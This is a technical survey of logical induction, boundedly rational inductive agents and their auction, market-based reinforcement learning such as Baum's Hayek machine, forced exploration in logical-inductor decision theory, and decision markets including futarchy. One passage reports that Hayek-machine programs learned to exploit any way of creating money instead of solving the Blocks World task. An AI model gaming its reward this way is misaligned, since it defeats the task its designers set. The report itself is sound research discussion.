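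Logical induction has a partial solution that needs no subsidy. A trader can commit in advance to a method for finding theories. For example, its program might look each day for the shortest rule that fits all the results so far, and then bet on what that rule predicts next. If this has worked well, the trader will be wealthy by the time it finds a new rule on day 500, and it can back the rule with all that wealth. The old evidence counts because it determined which rule the trader chose. The trader earns money only from predictions about the future, so it loses money if its method produces overfitted rules.

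This seems to me the most convincing of the proposals.

It avoids both the overfitting and the need to rerun the market, but it works only for theories that come from a method already in the market. A theory from any other source still starts with almost no wealth.

### Wealth and truth

Some supporters of logical induction see it as the beginning of a formal theory of scientific method, with traders in the role of theories. Like a scientific theory, a trader can make no predictions on most questions. Conservation of energy doesn't predict the half-life of tritium, and nobody counts this against it. New traders can also enter at any time, whereas Solomonoff induction assumes that the truth is among the hypotheses from the start. On this reading, a trader's wealth is something like a theory's degree of truth.

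The supporters themselves see problems with that last step. Traders have to divide wealth among themselves even when their theories are equally close to the truth. If a theory with 20% of the money splits into 100 versions that differ only in trivial details, each has 0.2%, though all are as close to the truth as the original. Grouping similar traders together creates the same problem between groups, since the groups compete for money too.

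Wealth also depends on what everyone else believes. A trader profits from the prime number theorem, which describes how common primes are, only while the market's prices for claims about primes are less accurate than the theorem's estimates. Once prices match those estimates, a newcomer can't profit from the same theorem. In a market of Kelly bettors, a trader's wealth measures how much the trader has improved on market prices. A trader can get richer by being right about one question that everyone else gets wrong than by being right about a hundred questions on which everyone agrees.

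A critic of this reading objects that wealth means even less in the original algorithm, because the starting weights are arbitrary and the algorithm never drops a trader for being poor. Losses reduce a trader's weight but never to zero, so the algorithm has to keep simulating the trader. The critic thinks the reading fits bounded inductive rationality better, since a hypothesis without money isn't computed there at all.

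Other critics doubt that any record of predictions can measure truth. Astronomers could make Ptolemy's model of the planets as accurate as they liked by adding more circles to the orbits, but the circles don't exist. A market would still reward the model for its accuracy. This is a problem if wealth is meant to show what the world is really like, but not if a reasoner only needs good prices.

### Passing wealth to an improved theory

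When scientists find a mistake in a successful theory, they usually correct it rather than discard the theory, and the new version inherits most of the old one's credibility. In logical induction, a trader can keep its profits when it revises its strategy, but only if its program already contains the revision. Any other correction is a separate trader with its own place in the list of traders.

One suggestion is to let traders give money to each other. If a Kelly bettor with 20% of the market's money gives half of its share to a corrected version of itself, the new version starts with 10% instead of, say, one millionth. From then on, the market's total log loss can exceed the new version's by at most 2.3, instead of 13.8. Gifts don't create money, so the limit on total wealth still holds.

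Traders might also invest in each other and share the profits, or influence which traders the market adds next. The market would then have to track relationships between traders as well as their bets, and a bad investor could fund a family of bad theories. Nobody has yet proved that a market with these features learns faster, and even their proponent is unsure whether they are important or just details that the original theory was right to leave out.

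## Can traders with budgets choose actions directly?

When traders bet on sentences, the reasoner still has to turn the resulting prices into decisions. In bounded inductive rationality, the traders are hypotheses that recommend decisions directly and promise a reward for each. Oesterheld and colleagues consider an agent that faces a series of decision problems, each with a finite list of options. In round *t*, the agent chooses an option and receives a reward *r*ₜ between 0 and 1. It never learns what rewards the other options would have given, and the theory doesn't assume that those rewards are well defined.

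The agent also estimates its reward in each round. The theory has one requirement for these estimates and another for how the agent treats hypotheses that predict a higher reward than it estimates.

### The two requirements

Let *e*ₜ be the agent's estimate in round *t*. Its total overestimation after *n* rounds is

(*e*₁ − *r*₁) + (*e*₂ − *r*₂) + … + (*e*ₙ − *r*ₙ).

The agent must not overestimate on average in the long run. For any positive margin, such as 0.01, its total overestimate after *n* rounds, divided by *n*, must eventually stay below that margin. Underestimating is allowed, so the requirement is weak by itself. An agent that always estimates zero meets it even if it picks the worst option every time.

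The other requirement concerns rejected hypotheses. The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round where the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. It may do this a finite number of times without giving a reason. If it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, it needs a test set, which is a set of rounds in which it chose the option that the hypothesis recommended. Let *h*ₜ be the promise in round *t*. The record of the hypothesis up to round *n* is

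Σ (*r*ₜ − *h*ₜ), summed over the test rounds up to *n*,

and this must fall to minus infinity along the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis. A single test changes the record by at most 1, so the agent has to test the hypothesis infinitely often. An agent that meets this condition covers the hypothesis. An agent that covers every hypothesis in some set, and doesn't overestimate, is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, for that set. The set might contain every program that runs within a certain time limit, for example.

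Together, the requirements determine what the agent does if it must choose in each round between a new remote digit of π and a certain 0.6. One hypothesis always recommends the 0.6 and promises a reward of exactly 0.6. Its record is always zero, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and from some round on the agent's estimates are at least 0.6. Because the agent may not overestimate, its average reward must also reach 0.6. If no feasible method predicts the digits, choosing them earns only 0.5 on average, so the agent must take the 0.6 in nearly every round.

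If the certain payment were 0.4, the important hypotheses would be those that recommend the digit and promise 0.49, 0.499 and so on. Because they promise slightly less than 0.5, their records rise in the long run instead of drifting around zero.

### An auction that meets both requirements

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by constructing one. This agent runs the auction from the first section, in which wealth caps each bid and the winner pays its bid and collects the reward. The agent uses the winning bid as its estimate. Every hypothesis starts with no wealth and receives an allowance in each round, whether or not it wins.

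In the paper's example, the allowance for hypothesis *i* in round *n* is

A(*n*, *i*) = 1 / (*n* × *i*²).

Other formulas also work if the total paid to each hypothesis grows without limit over time and the average amount paid per round to all hypotheses together shrinks to zero.

The limit on overestimation follows from adding up the money. The agent's estimate is the winning bid, so any overestimation in a round is exactly what the winner loses in that round. It follows that

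total wealth = total allowances − total overestimation.

No hypothesis can have negative wealth, because it never bids more than it has and rewards are never negative. Total overestimation therefore can't exceed the total allowances. With the formula above, the allowances over *N* rounds add up to

(1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/*N*) × (1 + ¼ + 1/9 + 1/16 + …).

For 1,000 rounds, the first sum is about 7.49 and the second is π²/6, or about 1.645, so the total is their product, about 12.3. The agent's estimates can therefore exceed its rewards by at most about 0.012 per round on average. Over a million rounds, the total is only about 23.7, or 0.00002 per round. These limits hold even if an opponent who knows the agent's program chooses the rewards.

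To prove coverage, suppose the agent rejects a hypothesis infinitely often. In each of those rounds the hypothesis promised more than the winning bid, so its wealth must have been below 1 and too small to cover a bid equal to its promise. If it won only finitely many auctions, its allowances would eventually raise its wealth above 1 for good. So it must win infinitely often, and these wins are its test set. Its allowances add up to infinity but its wealth keeps returning below 1, so its total losses in those tests are unbounded.

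The published proof subtracts a hypothesis's full promise each time it wins, but a hypothesis with too little wealth pays less than it promised. The conclusion still holds, because the hypothesis's record is then even worse than its losses imply.

Unlike logical induction, the auction needs allowances so that hypotheses that have lost their money can bid again. In the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues, a budgeted copy of a trader never trades again once it overspends, but copies with larger budgets keep trading. In the auction, a hypothesis that lost its money early might have been unlucky, or its advice might be good only in later problems. The agent sees the rewards of only the options it takes, so it can't find out without trying the hypothesis again.

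### How long a new hypothesis waits

Small allowances limit how much the agent overestimates, but they also delay new hypotheses. Until its first win, hypothesis *i* has only its accumulated allowances, so it can't bid 1 until the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … reaches *i*². This sum grows roughly logarithmically, so the wait grows roughly like *e* to the power *i*².

| Place in the list | Rounds to afford a bid of 0.5 | Rounds to afford a bid of 1 |
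|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 31 |
| 3 | 51 | 4,550 |
| 4 | 1,674 | about 5 million |
| 5 | about 151,000 | about 4 × 10¹⁰ |

A hypothesis in tenth place waits about 10⁴³ rounds to make a full bid. In practice the wait is longer, because an agent can't simulate infinitely many hypotheses at once. The paper's computable version pays hypothesis *i* nothing until round *i* + 1, which delays the third hypothesis's first full bid from about round 4,550 to about round 28,000.

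A good hypothesis can sometimes win without a full bid. If the others bid 0.1, a hypothesis that can earn 0.9 wins as soon as it has slightly more than 0.1, and its profit of about 0.8 immediately makes it wealthy. The long waits occur when the agent is already doing fairly well. If the standing bid is 0.5, the same hypothesis in fifth place waits about 151,000 rounds, and the agent loses 0.4 per round.

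Larger allowances would shorten the wait. The formula 1/(√*n* × *i*²) also meets both conditions, and it lets the fifth hypothesis bid 1 after 175 rounds and the tenth after about 2,600. But it raises the limit on average overestimation over the first 1,000 rounds from 0.012 to about 0.1. The allowances are in effect the agent's budget for experiments, and the theory requires only that this budget never runs out and that the amount per round becomes negligible.

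### The Simplified Adversarial Offer

Testing a hypothesis that is always wrong wastes experiments, so it matters how often the auction repeats them. Oesterheld and colleagues use a problem called the Simplified Adversarial Offer. One option pays 0.5 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's own program, run on this problem, chooses the certain option, and 0 otherwise, so the agent gets nothing whenever it takes the second option.

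An agent that knew everything about its own program could not choose the better option here. If it knew it would take the certain 0.5, it would know that the other option was worth 1, and would switch. If it knew it would take the other option, it would know that the other option was worth nothing, and would switch back. Standard Bayesian decision theory therefore gives no consistent recommendation for a deterministic agent in this problem.

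One hypothesis recommends the certain option and promises a reward of 0.5. The option always yields that reward, so a BRIA's estimate is at least 0.5 in all but finitely many rounds. To earn that much on average, the BRIA has to take the certain option in nearly every round.

Suppose this safe hypothesis is first in the list, and the second is a false hypothesis that recommends the other option and promises a reward of 1. The safe hypothesis can soon afford to bid 0.5 every time, and it breaks even when it wins. The false hypothesis collects allowances until it has a little more than 0.5, then wins an auction, pays everything it has and receives no reward.

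To win again, it needs to collect another 0.5. Between rounds *s* and *N*, it receives about ¼ × ln(*N*/*s*), which reaches 0.5 when *N*/*s* is *e*², or about 7.4. So each wait is about 7.4 times as long as the whole history up to the last test, less that history itself. If the first hypothesis wins the tie in round 1, when nobody has any money, the tests happen in these rounds:

| Test | Round | Multiple of the previous test's round |
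|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | |
| 2 | 34 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 249 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 1,837 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 13,571 | 7.4 |
| 6 | 100,274 | 7.4 |

In the first 100,000 rounds, the agent takes the worthless option five times and loses 2.5 in total. The multiple would be about 1.65 if the false hypothesis were first in the list and 90 if it were third.

With the larger allowances of 1/(√*n* × *i*²), the tests would happen in rounds 4, 9, 16, 25 and every later square number, which makes 30 tests in the first 1,000 rounds instead of three. Larger allowances let good hypotheses be tried earlier, but they also let bad ones be tried more often.

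The problem simplifies one from *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021). A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box the buyer takes has a 25% chance of containing $3, so he loses 25 cents on average.

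Causal decision theory, which evaluates an option by its effects, nevertheless recommends buying. The buyer can't change what is already in the boxes, and before choosing, he must assign at least one of them a probability of 50% or more of containing $3. That box appears to be worth at least 50 cents more than its price. In the auction, a hypothesis that repeatedly made this promise would lose 75 cents per purchase relative to what it promised, and would soon be too poor to win against a hypothesis that recommended buying nothing.

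### Why hypotheses have to make promises

Under a simpler theory, the agent would test different strategies and follow those that had earned the most. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that this can fail if the agent tests its strategies on different problems. Suppose the agent receives whichever number it picks, choosing between 0.3 and 0.4 in odd rounds and between 0.6 and 0.9 in even rounds. One strategy always takes the larger number, and another takes the smallest number above one half if there is one. If the agent tests the first strategy only in odd rounds and the second only in even rounds, the first earns 0.4 per round and the second 0.6, so the worse strategy looks better.

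Promises correct for this because each test compares the reward with what the hypothesis promised for that problem. The better strategy can promise 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.9 in even ones. Its rewards meet both promises, so the agent can't keep rejecting it, whichever rounds the agent uses for testing. Random testing would also work, but it would require assuming a source of randomness that the environment can't predict.

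The usual standard in research on repeated decisions is low regret, measured here in lost reward. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a deterministic agent has a regret of 0.5 in every round. It either takes the certain 0.5 when the other option would have given 1, or takes the other option and gets 0 when it could have had the certain 0.5. An agent with access to suitable randomness can bring its average regret to zero, but Oesterheld and colleagues argue that this isn't always a sensible aim.

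Their example is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which the payoffs depend on a prediction of the agent's choice. If the agent chooses option 1 with probability *p*, option 1 pays ¼ + *p*/2 and option 2 pays *p*/4 more. An agent that always chooses option 1 earns 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, because option 2 would have paid 1. An agent that always chooses option 2 has no regret but earns only 0.25. A BRIA learns to earn at least 0.75, because a hypothesis can recommend option 1 with a promised reward of 0.75, which the agent then receives.

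Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem, and a defender of causal decision theory would say that the agent with 0.75 gave up reward it could have had. The example still shows that low regret and high reward can be opposite goals when the environment predicts the agent.

### What the theorems guarantee

The auction needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers, and Theorem 2 shows this is unavoidable. If a BRIA ran within the same time limit as its hypotheses, and in infinitely many rounds had at least two options and an estimate below 1, a hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice in each of those rounds, recommend a different option and promise 1. The agent would reject this hypothesis infinitely often without ever testing it, which the second requirement forbids.

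Theorem 3 covers options with a guaranteed payoff. If an efficient program can always identify an option that pays at least some known amount when the agent chooses it, the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of those amounts. An agent that can always decline to bet without loss therefore can't keep losing money to a bookmaker on average.

Theorem 4 extends this to unpredictable payoffs. If no method within a given computing limit can pick out rounds in which an option pays more or less than its stated average, the agent earns at least that average in the long run. The digits of π are the main example, if they are as hard to predict as they appear. The limit must be high enough to cover the agent's own computation, because otherwise the agent's choice of test rounds could favor those with low payoffs.

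The last theorem is about two BRIAs that repeatedly play a game against each other. In the long run, each earns at least its maximin payoff, which is the most it could guarantee itself with a single fixed action. Any pattern of play that gives both players more than this is possible, to within an arbitrarily small error. Game theorists call such results folk theorems.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, suppose both players earn 0.7 if they cooperate and 0.3 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 1 and the other earns nothing. The maximin payoff is 0.3, so lasting cooperation is possible. In the paper's construction, the players might cooperate in 90% of rounds and always estimate 0.5. They use the rest for tests, in which the opponent does whatever is worst for the tester. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 1 then earns 0.3 in each test, and its record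 falls without limit.

This construction relies on a gap in the second requirement, which lets the agent choose its own test rounds. A hypothesis that recommends cooperating and promises 0.6 would keep its promise in nine rounds out of ten, but the agent can reject it because it tests the hypothesis only when the opponent defects. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is compatible with the criterion, but gives no reason to expect two agents that run the auction to cooperate.

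These guarantees all concern long-run averages. An agent that meets the criterion can still take the worthless option in round 100,274, and no theorem establishes when such mistakes become rare enough to ignore. The model also limits the damage by assuming that no choice can lose more than 1 unit of reward. If one decision in a million had far higher stakes than the rest, scaling all rewards to fit between 0 and 1 would make the ordinary decisions almost worthless, and the important one could still come up during a test.

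The agent is also myopic. It learns to choose the option with the highest reward in the current round, regardless of the effect on later rounds. It places no value on an option that gives no reward now but makes a large reward possible later.

### The Hayek machine

Older research used auctions to handle this kind of delayed reward. In John Holland's classifier systems of the 1980s, simple rules bid to become active, and the winners paid the rules that had been active just before them. Eric Baum introduced a stricter version, the Hayek machine, in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996).

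Its later form, described in Baum and Durdanovic's *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (2000), closely resembles the auction of Oesterheld and colleagues. Each program estimates the value of the situation its actions would lead to, and bids the smaller of this estimate and its wealth. Unlike in that auction, the winner pays its bid to the previous winner. It then acts, and collects any reward from the world as well as the next winner's bid.

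Suppose that three programs act in turn and only the last action earns a reward, of 10:

| Program | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 8 from the second program | 2 |
| Second | 8 | 9 from the third program | 1 |
| Third | 9 | 10 from the world | 1 |

The first program makes a profit because it leaves the world in a state that the second will pay 8 for. In the BRIA auction, the first two programs would lose their bids, since their own rounds pay nothing. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) discuss both systems in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* and point out that in equilibrium each program has an incentive to bid the full value of the current state, including later rewards. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses an auction in which the winner pays only the second-highest bid. In that auction, the best overall policy is a Nash equilibrium,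 meaning that no program gains by changing its bids while the others keep theirs.

Baum and Durdanovic tested their system on a puzzle called Blocks World. The programs had to copy a stack of colored blocks by moving blocks between three other stacks, and they received a reward only for a complete copy. The system started from random code, with one built-in function that counted the correctly placed blocks. After about a week of training, the best run solved almost 90% of problems with stacks 200 blocks high. Other methods had managed at most eight blocks. Without the counting function, the system reached stacks of about 50 blocks.

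The way the winner was chosen was crucial. When Baum and Durdanovic picked the winner at random, with probabilities proportional to the bids, the system never solved problems with more than six blocks.

They also tried breaking the rule that one program's payment is another's income. Whenever there was a way to create money, the programs learned to exploit it instead of solving the puzzle. The allowances in the BRIA auction are also newly created money, but no hypothesis can increase its allowance by its behavior, and the total per round becomes negligible. In the Hayek machine, newcomers get their starting money from a successful parent program, which receives a share of their profits. A program is removed once its wealth falls below its starting capital, so an unlucky program may never get a second test.

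In *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber found a later version of the machine hard to reproduce. Their implementation typically got stuck after stacks of five blocks. When they supplied five programs known to solve the puzzle, the system reached stacks of 30 within 1,000 problems, but it slowed down considerably once these programs could create offspring. This was probably because each newcomer bid slightly more than its rivals, so it always won and interrupted a working team. In the BRIA auction, by contrast, newcomers may wait billions of rounds before they can interrupt anyone.

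Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, use the same rule for newcomers in an economy of language-model agents. Each new agent gets a fixed bid just above its competitors' in the first situation where it can act, which guarantees it one test. After that, the system deletes the agent if its wealth falls below zero. On a set of mathematics problems, agents that could each write only short answers improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run. A single agent with the same model and no such restriction scored 51.9%. The economy averaged 43.9% across runs, so it didn't reliably beat the single agent on this test. Changing the rewards, or the rent that agents pay to stay in the population, lowered the average further.

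Combining the BRIA auction with long-term plans also raises the problem of who may buy out whom. A forum post, *The Hyena problem in long-term planning*, considers a bidder that buys the right to a future reward by committing the agent to an action. After the action, a coin toss decides whether the reward is 15 or 5, so the right is worth 10 on average. If bidders never have to sell, a rich early bidder can buy rights far into the future and use the steady income to keep everyone else out.

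If the original bidder has to sell to anyone who offers more than it paid, a "hyena" can wait for the coin toss before making an offer. If the toss yields 15, the hyena offers slightly more than 10, and otherwise it offers nothing. The original bidder then receives about 10 or 5, which is 7.5 on average for a right that cost 10. Bidding 8 instead doesn't help, because the hyena then only has to beat 8, and the bidder receives about 8 or 5. The bidder can avoid an average loss only by paying 5 or less. The agent might then choose a worse action that nobody can buy out in this way.

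In the Hayek machine, the current owner can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs nothing because it would be paying itself. This is only a partial answer, because the owner has to notice how the coin landed and, according to the post, bidders would then need to track many details that don't matter to the original decision. Competition between hyenas would also help by pushing the resale price up toward 15, but only if at least two of them can afford to bid that much.

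## How should a reasoner act on prices that have not settled?

A reasoner often has to choose before the bets that bear on its choice have settled. A logical inductor has a reason to act on today's prices, because in the long run they match what it expects its later prices to be. But prices about the effects of an action can stay wrong forever if the reasoner never takes that action, because no trader then loses money on them.

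### Trusting later prices

In ordinary probability theory, a detective who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her of a suspect's guilt should already be convinced today. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a similar result for logical inductors. Suppose an efficient program writes out one sentence a day, and a deferral function assigns a later day *f*(*n*) to each day *n*. Then, as *n* grows, the difference between the *n*th sentence's price on day *n* and the market's expected value, that same day, for its price on day *f*(*n*) approaches zero.

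The market's expected values also come from prices. On day 10, the expected value of a quantity between 0 and 1 is the average price of ten sentences, which state that the quantity is above 0, above 0.1, and so on up to 0.9. If the market gives probability 1 to the quantity being 0.5, five of these sentences cost a dollar and five cost nothing, so the average is 0.5.

The Self-Trust theorem shows, roughly, that if the reasoner supposes a sentence will later cost more than 95 cents, it gives the sentence a probability of at least about 95% under that supposition, even if the sentence looks unlikely today. The theorem uses a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one to allow for self-referential sentences such as "my price on day *f*(*n*) will be below 50 cents". If that sentence's later price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false, so the reasoner shouldn't trust that price.

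These results hold only in the limit. The reasoner first has to learn how its own prices behave, and no general method can compute how long that will take. The criterion also allows any finite number of bad days. An agent with one important decision to make on day 100 therefore can't rely on these results.

Today's price and the expected later price also don't determine whether the agent should wait. In the choice between a binary digit of π and a certain 0.6, both are 50 cents. If the agent can compute the digit by tomorrow, half of the time it will get 1, and otherwise it will take the 0.6, for an average of 0.8. Waiting is worth 0.2, so the agent should wait if the delay costs less than that. For the 10^100th digit, both prices are again 50 cents, but waiting is worth nothing because the price will still be 50 cents on any day the agent could wait for.

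An unsettled price differs from a settled one in how far it is likely to move. A logical inductor can put prices on sentences about its own later prices, so an agent could in principle estimate this movement, but doing so also takes computing time. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm doesn't "think about what to think about" and is not a method for making decisions.

### Bets on actions that nobody takes

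To compare two actions, an agent needs to know the reward it can expect from each. Logical inductors define the probability of B given A in the usual way, by dividing the price of "A and B" by the price of A. Suppose "I take the risky option" costs 40 cents, and "I take the risky option and it succeeds" costs 20 cents. The probability of success if the agent takes the risky option is then 50%.

A trader who finds 50% too low can buy one share of the second sentence for 20 cents and sell half a share of the first, also for 20 cents. When the agent takes the option, the trader gains 50 cents if it succeeds and loses 50 cents if it fails. If the agent doesn't take it, all the shares are worthless and the trader breaks even, as if the bet had been refunded. The trader's money is free again once the deductive process has determined what the agent did.

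In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) shows how such refunds can mislead an agent. Each day the agent takes either 5 or 10, and its reward is a tenth of that number. It takes 5 if the market's expected reward for 5 is higher, and 10 otherwise. Garrabrant describes a logical inductor that leads this agent to take 5 forever. One trader starts with most of the money and bets, correctly, that taking 5 yields 0.5 and, incorrectly, that taking 10 yields nothing. Because the agent never takes 10, the trader never loses money on the incorrect bet.

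A simplified market with $100 in it shows the role of wealth. A contract on 10 pays the agent's reward in dollars if the agent takes 10, and the market refunds it otherwise. A pessimist stakes $98 on a reward of zero, and informed traders stake $2 on a reward of 1. As in Manski's model, the price is the informed traders' share of the money, or 2 cents. The contract on 5 costs 50 cents, so the agent takes 5, everyone who bet on 10 gets their money back, and the pessimist has $98 again the next day. If the agent took 10 just once, the pessimist would lose everything and the price would rise to a dollar.

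The pessimist can use the same $98 to back its bets on both contracts, because the agent takes only one of the two numbers and so at least one set of bets is void in every plausible world. The limit on a market's total log loss doesn't help either, because it covers only forecasts that get a result.

Garrabrant's argument shows that the logical induction criterion permits such a market, but not that one is likely to arise. A commenter on the post also points out that this particular agent can easily avoid the problem, because the definition of the reward implies that taking 10 yields 1. A market that prices proved sentences at a dollar would therefore get the answer right. The problem remains for actions whose effects are too hard to prove in the time available.

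Another comment suggests adding wealthy traders who bet that the agent might take each action, so that no action ever looks impossible. Making the market believe that the agent might take 10 wouldn't bankrupt the pessimist, which loses money only when the agent actually does so.

### Forced exploration

Garrabrant considers making the agent explore, which means sometimes taking an action regardless of its expected reward. The agent takes any action whose market probability is below, say, 1%. If the sentence "I take 10" cost clearly less than a cent, the agent would take 10 and buyers would collect a dollar. The price therefore stays near a cent, and the agent takes 10 about once in 100 days, on days that no efficient trader can predict.

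The pessimist can survive a few of these days by staking less, since it only has to stake slightly more than the informed traders to keep the price of the contract on 10 below 50 cents. But whenever the agent explores, the pessimist loses that stake and the informed traders double their money.

| Times the agent has explored 10 | Pessimist | Informed traders | Agent's usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
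| 0 | $98 | $2 | 5 |
| 1 | $96 | $4 | 5 |
| 2 | $92 | $8 | 5 |
| 3 | $84 | $16 | 5 |
| 4 | $68 | $32 | 5 |
| 5 | $36 | $64 | 10 |

At one exploration per 100 days, this takes about 500 days. From then on, the agent usually takes 10 and explores 5 about once in 100 days, so it loses an average of 0.05 a day on the original scale of 5 and 10. That loss is small, but Garrabrant notes that exploration could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions, some of which include a very bad option.

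The agent could explore less and less often as time passes. *Density Zero Exploration*, which writes up another of Garrabrant's ideas, requires the exploration rate to shrink to zero, so that the agent eventually loses almost nothing per day by exploring. It also requires the daily rates to add up to infinity, so that no pessimist can outlast the exploration. A rate of 1/*n* on day *n* meets both requirements, but 2^(−*n*) fails the second, because the agent would explore only once on average, however long it ran.

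The next table compares these rates with a fixed rate of 1%. If the informed traders start with a millionth of the money instead of 2%, they need 19 explorations instead of five.

| Exploration rate | Average number in 1,000 days | Days for an average of 5 | Days for an average of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 500 | 1,900 |
| 1/*n* | 7.5 | 83 | about 100 million |
| 2^(−*n*) | 1 | never | never |

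Even a rate of 1/*n* can fail if the important decisions come only on certain days, such as days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The rates on those days are ½, ¼, ⅛, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1, so a rich pessimist who bets only on those days may never run out of money. *Density Zero Exploration* fixes this by giving a positive weight to every set of days that an efficient program can pick out, with weights that add up to 1. On the *k*th day in a set, the set adds its weight divided by *k* to the exploration rate.

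The total exploration within each set is then infinite, but it can build up extremely slowly. If the powers of two have a weight of 1/1,000, it takes about 10^434 days that are powers of two for this rule to add an average of one exploration on such days.

*A Difficulty With Density Zero Exploration* describes another problem caused by late results. The agent's exploration depends on market prices and isn't truly random, so we have to prove that it continues. The natural proof uses a trader who sells shares in "the agent explores on day *n*" for about 1/*n* dollars each. If exploration stopped, the trader would keep collecting money and never pay out.

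But suppose the result for day *n* arrives on day 2*n*. A trader that sells one share every day has about 500 undecided shares on day 1,000, each of which might cost it a dollar, and this possible debt keeps growing. If it waits for each result before selling again, it trades on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and its income never reaches $2, so it can't exploit the market this way either.

An update to the post explains that the proof works after all if results arrive in time on some predictable sequence of days and the agent explores often enough on those days. In this example, the agent could explore at a rate of 1/*k* on day 2^*k*. A trader who sold one share at a time would then collect 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … dollars, a sum that grows without bound.

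### When honest betting requires random choices

Economists faced the same problem in decision markets, where an organisation asks traders to forecast the result of each option and then chooses one. Robin Hanson proposed these markets in 1999 and suggested cancelling all bets on the rejected options. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give an example in which this rule rewards a trader for lying.

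A company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever has the higher market forecast of making a profit. The current forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance. Experts earn a score for improving a forecast. Under the scoring rule in this example, an expert who moves a forecast from *p* to their true belief *q* earns 2 × (*q* − *p*)² on average.

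If the expert honestly lowers the solar forecast to 1/3, the company chooses wind. The market cancels the solar bets, and the expert earns nothing because it didn't change the wind forecast. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the expert expects to earn 2 × (1/3)² = 2/9. The expert loses nothing by lying about wind because the market cancels the wind bets.

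Othman and Sandholm first noted this type of manipulation and showed that a decision rule without randomness can't always make honesty an expert's best choice. Chen and colleagues prove that honesty requires every option to have a positive probability of being chosen, whatever the forecasts. If the rule gave an option no chance after some forecast, an expert's beliefs about that option couldn't affect the expert's expected score. Two experts who disagreed only about that option would then do best with the same report, which would be dishonest for at least one of them.

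They also show that the company can make honesty the better strategy by choosing at random and dividing the expert's score by the probability it gave the chosen option. Suppose it gives the option with the better forecast a 99% chance and the other 1%. The honest expert's solar correction then counts only 1% of the time, but its score is 100 times larger, so it still adds 2/9 on average. Lying about wind would lower the expert's average score by 2 × (2/5)² = 0.32, which is more than the solar correction adds.

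The calculation works only if the expert can afford the larger losses. Suppose each point of score is worth $1. If the company chooses solar and makes a profit, the honest expert loses two thirds of a point multiplied by 100, or about $67. An expert with a budget of $1 could lower the solar forecast to just above wind's 40%, which risks only about 50 cents, but the company would still choose solar 99% of the time. Lowering it to just below 40% would make the company unlikely to choose solar, but would risk about $50. So an informed trader with little money may be unable to change the decision, even if the scoring rule rewards honesty perfectly.

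The company must also cover the larger payouts. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that passes this risk to a third party.

Random choice is also an odd requirement for someone who has paid for good advice. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that the random rule can choose the best option almost always, by giving it a very high probability. But the company must still be willing to take the worst option occasionally, and its promise to do so must be credible. Few organisations would accept building the wrong power plant just to give forecasters a reason to report honestly.

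Chen and colleagues show that a company can avoid this by asking one expert for a recommendation instead of a forecast. For example, it could pay the expert a fixed share of the profit, so that recommending the better option is best for both. The auction in bounded inductive rationality works similarly, since the winning hypothesis receives the reward from its own recommendation. A hypothesis in this auction can't bet against an option, so a pessimistic one can block it only by outbidding the hypotheses that recommend it.

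### The debate over conditional prices

The dispute revived in 2025 over futarchy, Hanson's proposal to govern by decision markets. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the blogger Dynomight, argues that even perfect conditional prices would measure the wrong thing, because they reflect what people should expect on learning that someone took an action, which can differ from what the action causes.

Hanson explains the problem in *Decision Selection Bias* with a company that may dismiss its chief executive. Suppose a dismissal always adds $5 to the share price. The shares are worth $100 in good times and $60 in bad times, both equally likely, and only the board knows which it is. If the board dismisses the chief executive only in bad times, the market expects a price of $65 after a dismissal and $100 otherwise, so a dismissal appears to lower the share price by $35. If the board decided by tossing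 a coin, the market would expect $85 after a dismissal and $80 otherwise, and the difference would be the true effect of $5.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson replies to Dynomight that prices conditional on random decisions solve the problem. This is right for the example, but it brings back the drawback of sometimes having to decide at random. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes making real decisions with this kind of market as an apparently hard problem.

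This bias matters less inside a reasoner, because an agent that chooses by its own market's prices has no board with private information. The refunds matter more, because the same prices determine both the agent's choice and which bets are cancelled.

### Small budgets and large decisions

A budget limits what a trader can lose, but not the damage from a decision that the trader influences. In the solar example, suppose a successful investment makes $150 million and a failed one makes nothing. The lie reduces the chance of success from 2/5 to 1/3, which costs the company $10 million on average and earns the expert 22 cents.

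The same mismatch exists inside a reasoner. Logical inductors calculate expected values for quantities scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so the pessimist's $98 has the same effect whether the agent is choosing between $5 and $10 or between $5 billion and $10 billion. Limiting a trader's profits doesn't help, because the pessimist can control the decision without making a profit.

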